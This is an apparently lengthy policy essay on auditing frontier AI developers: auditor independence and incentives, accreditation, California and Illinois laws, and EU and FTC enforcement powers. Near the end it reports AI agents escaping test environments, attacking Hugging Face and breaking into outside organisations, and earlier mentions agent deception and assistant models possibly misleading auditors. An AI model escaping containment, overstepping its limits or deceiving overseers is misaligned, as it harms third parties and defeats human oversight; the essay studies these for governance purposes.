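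In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people again. Another noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their access proved inadequate. The first commenter is right about the terms, and a developer could have used them to hide something. But the report contains a great deal that OpenAI had reason to dislike, and its detailed list of limits lets readers discount the findings where they should. A legally required audit would at least take the decision to invite an auditor away from the developer, although who chooses and pays the auditor would still matter.

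### Objections to relying on audits

A weak audit may do harm if people treat it as proof of safety. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are hiding a serious problem, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If a quick audit catches 3 of the 10, then 97 developers receive a clean report, including 7 with a hidden problem. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a hidden problem is still about 7%, compared with 10% before the audit. If a thorough audit catches 9 of the 10, the chance falls to about 1%, but its clean reports might be worded the same as those from the quick audit.

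Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the common belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. They promise less than that, and companies such as Enron and Wirecard collapsed despite having auditors. Assurance levels would help readers who know what they mean, but a developer is more likely to advertise that it passed an audit than that the auditor took its statements on trust.

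Developers who know exactly what an auditor will check may also prepare for those checks and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want auditors to choose their own tests and follow up anything suspicious. But if auditors have too much freedom, their results become hard to compare, and a developer can look for an auditor with lenient methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit while letting the methods change. They also want auditors to state their questions and criteria before seeing any results, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria afterwards to suit the developer.

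Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and each auditor is another person who could lose a laptop or accept a bribe. An auditor may also work for a competitor. Companies negotiating a merger handle similar risks by giving sensitive files to a small team that takes no part in commercial decisions. Auditors can work at the developer's offices, as METR did, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. These measures reduce the risk, but dividing the work can weaken the audit, since an auditor who sees only one part of a company may miss a problem that involves several.

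The direct cost of an audit looks small for the companies that the Illinois law covers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. But the cost estimates may be too low. METR used about $400,000 of model credits in six days on seven questions about one incident, while the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit is $300,000 to $600,000. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois Act as $1 million. That is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so the penalty might not persuade a developer that cared only about money to comply.

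Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Auditing a frontier developer takes knowledge of AI, security and governance, and sometimes of biology or nuclear weapons. Many people with this knowledge work for the developers or own shares in them. If a law requires more audits than competent auditors can carry out, developers will get rushed audits.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for examining them. No one could have read METR's transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made errors that took some time to discover, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied. In one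 case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

METR said that its method would not have protected it if the assistants had deliberately misled it. It found no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic to the agents, but using it could have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Auditors could avoid this risk by running a freely available model on the developer's computers, if they had one good enough for the work and could be sure that nobody at the company had altered it.

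## Who pays, licenses and checks the auditors

Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission an audit every year, but each developer will choose its own auditor. If an auditor reports that Company B cut short the tests of its most capable model, B may hire a different auditor the following year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety already rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected.

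### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from B and expects to keep B as a client for another five years. An honest report harsh enough to end the relationship would cost the auditor $1.5 million. A lenient report would cost it $20 million in penalties and lost business if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected cost of the lenient report is $400,000, which is $1.1 million less than the cost of the honest one. The honest report is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 7.5%.

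A big accounting firm has thousands of clients, so it can afford to lose one, and a scandal could drive away the rest. An auditor of frontier developers might have only half a dozen possible clients. Many assessors are also small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says this makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

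Auditors who refuse payment still need access, as METR did for its unpaid investigation at OpenAI. Some organisations could survive losing that access. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but no threat to Redwood's existence. A firm that only did audits would be more vulnerable to such a loss.

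The problem is worse when an auditor also sells its client other services. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. A harsh audit would have put all of that income at risk.

Honest auditors can still favour a client. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, although nobody was paying them to. Much of an AI audit involves similarly ambiguous questions, such as whether two weeks of testing was enough.

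### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

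- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

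Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

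The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got them all at once. The central fund also paid auditors more than plants usually did, so some auditors may have become more accurate partly because they could afford to measure properly.

#### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Hundreds of plants and many auditors | A handful of developers and few qualified auditors |
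| Central payment | A fund paid a fixed fee | Developers could pay into a similar fund |
| Repeat checks | A technician measured the same chimney | Another team could rerun a test on a stored model, but could not easily repeat an interview |
| A common limit | Each pollutant had a legal limit | Developers write their own thresholds |

Random assignment could work with very few auditors. If three are qualified to audit B and a lottery picks one each year, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the job, whatever it wrote last time. A harsh report would therefore not cost an auditor future fees. One drawback of having so few auditors is that they would get to know the developers well. Another is that a regulator might hesitate to expel a bad auditor if that removed a third of the country's auditing capacity.

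A lottery would also force developers to show their most valuable secrets to people they did not choose. Developers could reasonably ask to exclude an auditor that works for a competitor or has poor security. The regulator would have to judge these objections, because a developer with an unlimited veto could reject every strict auditor.

Repeat checks would only partly carry over from Gujarat's plants to AI developers. A second team could confirm that B's model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises if B kept the model and the test settings. It would struggle to check an auditor's judgement that B's managers took safety seriously. The researchers in Gujarat could also spot cheating in the pattern of readings, because hundreds of plants faced the same limits. Half a dozen AI developers with different thresholds won't produce enough comparable results to spot cheating this way.

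### Smaller remedies

#### Disclosing conflicts

The least burdensome remedy is to make auditors disclose their interests. The Illinois law requires each audit report to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved and explain how the auditor manages them, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

But disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Regulators can use disclosure to decide whom to disqualify, but ordinary readers may not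 know how much to discount a conflicted auditor's report.

#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company they recently worked for, or from joining a company they recently audited. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, has published independence rules called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates the gaps with a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

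Bak-Coleman, a harsh critic, also complains that the rules let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. He considers the evaluations "clearly captured", but that doesn't follow from gaps in the rules. The gaps still matter because outsiders can't rule out a conflict of interest that nobody has to report.

The field is small, and many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them gained that knowledge at a developer. If a cooling-off rule barred them from auditing any company in the industry for several years, there might be too few auditors left. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would reduce the supply of auditors much less.

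#### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Each developer would pay the same amount whatever its auditor found, and couldn't move its money to another auditor. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that government should fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, so that none depended financially on a particular developer. The Federation of American Scientists wants a national clearinghouse to handle both accreditation and funding.

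Developers can still put pressure on auditors paid from a pooled fund. They might jointly push whoever runs the fund towards cheaper, shorter audits. They could also refuse access, or give auditors something valuable for free, as OpenAI did when it gave METR model credits. Pooled funding therefore works best alongside a legal right of access and a regulator that chooses the auditor.

#### Accreditation

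Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent, which an accreditor can withdraw. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. interface's *Position Statement* called on the European Commission's AI Office to create an accreditation scheme for evaluators and on governments to help fund the market. The AI Office has since held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, covered in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

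An accredited auditor still wants to keep its clients, but it has more to lose if it is caught being lenient. In the example above, suppose losing accreditation would raise the cost of exposure from $20 million to $40 million. A 4% chance of exposure would then be enough to make an honest audit more profitable than a lenient one. Accreditation helps only if someone looks for lenient audits.

### An auditor of auditors

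Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably benefit from stricter rules on who can do the work, but the question is a good one. The American accounting profession faced the same question after Enron collapsed. Accounting firms had reviewed one another's work, but for auditors of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

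Audit firms must register with the board, which writes auditing standards and can fine or ban firms that break them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory levy.

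The Act left clients paying their auditors, but it banned auditors from selling them many other services and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. The American reform mainly made it riskier for auditors to please their clients, whereas the one in Gujarat removed their reason to do so.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections work. Several countries refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) used these refusals to compare auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so the comparison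 is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would be.

The board may also have driven out bad auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for public-company audits after the Act. The firms that left did lower-quality work, on average, than those that stayed. AI auditing has so few firms that it has less room to lose the weak ones.

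Many audits are still poor. The board's inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those they reviewed in 2024. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was inadequate. But these figures come two decades after the reform, from a profession with detailed standards and far more experience than AI auditors have.

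Firms can also cheat the inspectors. Former and current board employees helped staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

An equivalent board for frontier AI could inspect every compulsory audit, because there might be only half a dozen a year. It would then have no secret list of audits selected for inspection that someone could steal. But its inspectors would need to see the same sensitive records as the auditors, and the board would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

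### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private organisations much more responsibility. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules lack legitimacy. They propose a market in regulation that works as follows:

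1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government licenses the ones whose methods look good enough.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

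For example, one private regulator might monitor how people use a model, while another might pay hackers to attack its safeguards. If both achieved the required outcome, developers would choose the cheaper or less disruptive one. Private regulators would then have an incentive to invent better methods, while a government department may not.

One objection to regulatory markets is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, so regulators would compete to be lenient. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose whichever credit-rating agency gave their mortgage investments the best rating. Supporters can reply that the government sets the required outcome, so regulators can compete only on how to reach it. A lenient regulator would attract clients at first but lose them all when it lost its licence.

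That reply depends on how quickly the government can detect failure. It is convincing for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much less so for catastrophes. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 5% chance. After five years, the careless regulator still has a 77% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. The government usually could not tell them apart.

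The government could instead measure something that happens more often. For example, it might hire its own testers to attack models that each private regulator had approved, and compare how often the attacks succeeded. This would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it would require the government to have some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly in the model, because companies adapt to how closely regulators are looking and regulators lose their reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when the government finds they missed something they should have caught. The results come from a model rather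 than a real market, but they show that a badly chosen reward could defeat the scheme.

### California's SB 813

The independent verification organisation (IVO) is based on the idea of a licensed private regulator. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, calls IVOs an "outcomes and market-based approach" in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, its account of a workshop that opened with a speech by Hadfield.

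California's bill became less like a regulatory market as it moved through the legislature. The 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in court. By June 2026, the bill instead called for a state commission to set two levels of safety standard. Amendments in August removed the commission and both standards. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

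The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs, along with procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and operate independently of the companies they assess. The law doesn't say when the agency must designate the first IVO.

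An IVO can accept payment at normal market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule forbids a bonus for a good report but doesn't remove the larger pressure to please the company in order to be hired again. In the earlier example, the auditor's fee for this year's audit was the same whatever it found, but the prospect of five more years of work tempted it to be lenient.

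Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence. But no developer has to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Like Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the framework has licensed private checkers, but it lacks the proposal's government-set outcomes and its requirement to buy the checkers' services.

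### The auditor registry

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, goes further by requiring anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The bill's independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), leave some familiar gaps.

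| Relationship | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A future job with the client | People cannot seek, negotiate or accept one while taking part in the audit | They can accept one the day after |
| A past job with the client | A 12-month ban for people who had a material role in what the audit covers | Other former employees may be able to start at once |
| Earlier work for the client | Auditors cannot check their own work | They may have done other work for the client |
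| The fee | Reasonable pay does not count as a conflict by itself | The client can still switch auditors |

A general rule also forbids any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. The agency could use this rule to close some of these gaps, and can also adopt stricter standards. An earlier draft would have dealt with one gap directly by banning auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit.

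Registered auditors must describe the limits of each audit in a report, including anything within its scope that they didn't assess and any important evidence they couldn't see. An auditor that tested a model remotely for three weeks without seeing the developer's internal logs would have to say so. The law requires the auditor to give this report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

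The registry is much weaker than the accounting board because the law doesn't require routine inspections. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement. But a client that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the public may never see the report. A complaint is most likely to come from an auditor's employee, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates them.

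Fees could become a problem for small auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors had to split that cost, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the system but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could subsidise the fees.

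The Illinois and California laws are also not well coordinated. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers a year before California's registry opens, and the registry appears to cover only audits connected with Californian law. California's SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

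### Virginia and Washington

Virginia's HB 797 would originally have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead directed a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission had to consider licensing only if it recommended one. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided $25,000 for the work.

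The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended. Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* in October that Cliff Hayes, who sponsored HB 797, has said the state will regulate AI in 2027.

A federal proposal goes further than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set conflict-of-interest rules, review the IVOs' findings and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. This comes closer to a working system because it would both require audits and supervise the auditors, although developers would apparently still choose which IVO to hire.

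### Whether California moved too early

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that the bill would create a new category of approved auditor before California had decided which AI systems need an audit or what an audit should examine. It also pointed out that IVOs would not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently tested methods. Courts and customers might trust the state's approval anyway. The group would rather build on international accreditation and have companies assess the effects of their own high-risk systems.

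The complaint about qualifications is strong, and the enacted law still leaves them to the agency. A designation that any plausible applicant could get would be worse than none, because it would make weak auditors look reliable. The argument about timing is less persuasive. Other trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and auditors lacked professional standards. The Assembly committee concluded that the lack of a system for qualifying auditors was the main obstacle to requiring audits. If lawmakers won't require audits until there are auditors, and won't qualify auditors until audits are required, neither will happen. Companies' assessments of their own systems also do not solve the original problem.

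The industry is not united on this. Although OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, it called the Californian laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement, CIO Dive reported.

The Center for Democracy and Technology also sees the laws as a small step forward. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, told CIO Dive that audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that assessments have to examine the most consequential ways a system creates risk, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect those people more than they protect AI companies.

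The Center's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed their behaviour. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report didn't prove that an employer had broken it. SB 813 gives developers even more freedom, since they don't have to hire an IVO.

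## Oversight agencies' powers to inspect and to punish false claims

A Californian developer that voluntarily hires an auditor can still withhold its worst test logs, and the auditor can only object in its report. Forcing a company to hand over evidence or punishing it for a false claim requires legal authority.

Four powers matter: demanding documents, testing a model, ordering changes and imposing fines. An agency that can only demand documents learns only what the company wrote down. If Company B never tested its model with good hacking tools, its records won't show what the model can do with them. An agency that runs its own tests could discover the problem, but B could keep selling the model unless somebody can order a change. Without the threat of a fine, B has little reason to answer the agency's request for documents.

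### Who holds which power

In December 2026, the European Commission holds all four powers over general-purpose models. No American or British body does.

| Body | Demand documents | Test a model | Order changes | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, mainly through its AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal from the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
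| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | Yes, by subpoena | No | Only through a court | Up to $1 million under the frontier AI laws, and up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |
| Emergency agencies in California and Illinois | Only the reports the law requires | No | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | No | Yes | Usually only after a company breaks an order |
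| US and UK government testing institutes | No | If the developer agrees | No | No |

SB 53 lets California's emergency office read a summary of a developer's risk assessment, but gives it no right to run the developer's model and check whether the summary is accurate. Ziosi therefore overstates the law's powers in describing it as empowering government bodies to verify what companies say.

Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's new Act, according to Latham & Watkins, so nobody else can step in if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling. A hospital harmed by B's model might still sue B for negligence, but it couldn't sue over B's breach of the Act. The Illinois emergency agency will at least have some funding, because it can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

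### How the AI Office could check a claim

National authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later start date, August 2027, for models on the market before August 2025.

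Suppose the AI Office doubts B's statement that its model solves only 40 of 100 hacking exercises. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can first request the test records that B must keep anyway, and anything else it needs to judge whether B is complying. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such a request. If B doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, which B can be fined for ignoring.

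The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model when it has too little information to assess compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can run the tests itself or appoint outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the access they can demand, which can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. METR had much less access at OpenAI, where it couldn't run the main model or search the company's data.

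B may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make B switch off any logging of what the testers do. From those logs, B could see which exercises the testers chose and train its next model to fail them.

Suppose the testers give the model better tools and it solves 60 exercises. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that B reduce the risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that B restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. B can be fined if it refuses. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

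The Commission can fine B only if it finds that B acted intentionally or negligently. B first receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages. B's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so B can't safely wait for one group of officials to leave.

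Agencies can punish some false claims more easily than others. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. If a developer exaggerated its safeguards in a public report but gave the Commission accurate records, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken some other duty in order to fine it. California's ban on false statements covers a developer's statements to anyone, including the public.

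### What California has to prove

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

To win a case against B, the attorney general would have to show that B made a statement on one of these subjects, that it was false or misleading, and that it was material, which in law generally means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. A literally true statement can mislead, as it would if B ran the hacking exercises five times, scored between 40 and 60, and reported only the 40.

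The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold. Suppose B reports that its model solves 40 exercises when it can really solve 60:

- B's testers used the best methods available and still got 40. The statement was wrong, but the exemption should protect B.
- The testers honestly believed the 40 but had used poor tools. The state could argue that a frontier developer had no reasonable basis for the claim.
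- The testers got 60 and B published 40. The exemption doesn't apply.

The state therefore doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. But it can't tell these cases apart without B's internal records and perhaps testimony from B's staff.

Claims about following a framework are easier to refute, because they can be checked against the framework itself. If a company promised two weeks of hacking tests and its records show two days, its claim that "we followed our framework" is false. Ambiguous frameworks weaken the state's case. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by explaining how it had always understood an unclear rule, and a company in court could likewise argue that its interpretation was honest and reasonable.

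The first part of the ban applies only to catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. B could therefore exaggerate how well it protects customers' files without violating that part, although other laws forbid companies from deceiving their customers.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false claims gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, even in interviews. This is a real drawback, since the law doesn't require executives to discuss the subject with journalists. But a large developer can't stay silent altogether, because it must publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The penalty is also too small to frighten a rich company.

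### Penalties and revenue

SB 53 originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million. Amendments cut it to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as a large frontier developer. At that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth, and the $3 million maximum is 0.6%, or a little more than two days' worth. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

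The European limit on fines is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, for companies with turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million. Smaller companies face a fixed limit of €15 million, which is a larger share of their turnover.

In the earlier example of deterrence, a false safety claim earned a company $200 million. Even if California were certain to impose its maximum penalty for one violation, the company would still come out $199 million ahead. If the company had $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, and the company could expect to lose money by lying if the chance of that fine exceeded one in three. Actual fines may be much lower, because the Commission must keep them proportionate and consider the gravity and duration of the breach.

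The Californian limit applies to each violation, so a company that made several false statements could owe several million dollars. It would take 200 violations to cancel the gain in the example. Besides the penalty, a judgment that B misled the public would help anyone else suing B, and business customers might leave.

### Cases under way

The FTC, California and the European Commission are examining what developers did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing.

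#### The FTC's subpoenas

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long. The agency wants records about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its investigators can then compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew. The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to third-party AI organisations.

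An FTC spokesperson said the investigation concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is therefore likely to test claims that customers relied on, such as a promise that a product is safe or that the company protects their data.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove intent, and good faith is not a defence. The focus on consumers limits the FTC's power, because a false sentence about an unreleased model, deep in a technical report, may never have influenced a purchase. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

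The FTC sent the subpoenas to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they don't establish that either company misled anyone. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its assurance that it experimented with dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that this assurance was misleading. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and that the company learned of the attack days later from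 Hugging Face. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

The complaint gives some idea of what a subpoena can achieve. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is useful, but the office says it could not get a detailed account of all the incidents. It says OpenAI sent it publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit strengthens the state's position because a judge can order OpenAI to produce the rest.

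The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and doesn't mention SB 53. Both laws have advantages that may explain this choice. Unfair competition law has no good-faith exemption and doesn't require the state to show a risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading message as a separate violation, so a message that misled a million people could in principle cost $2.5 billion. Nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove a danger to the public, which would give the state a way to change how OpenAI tests its models. But a case under these laws may not clarify what SB 53's ban means.

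#### The European requests

The Commission first used its new powers in August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Act already required developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published very little or nothing while nobody could enforce the requirement.

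OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

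In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission hadn't opened them, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation would test whether the companies had properly assessed and reduced the risks of their models.

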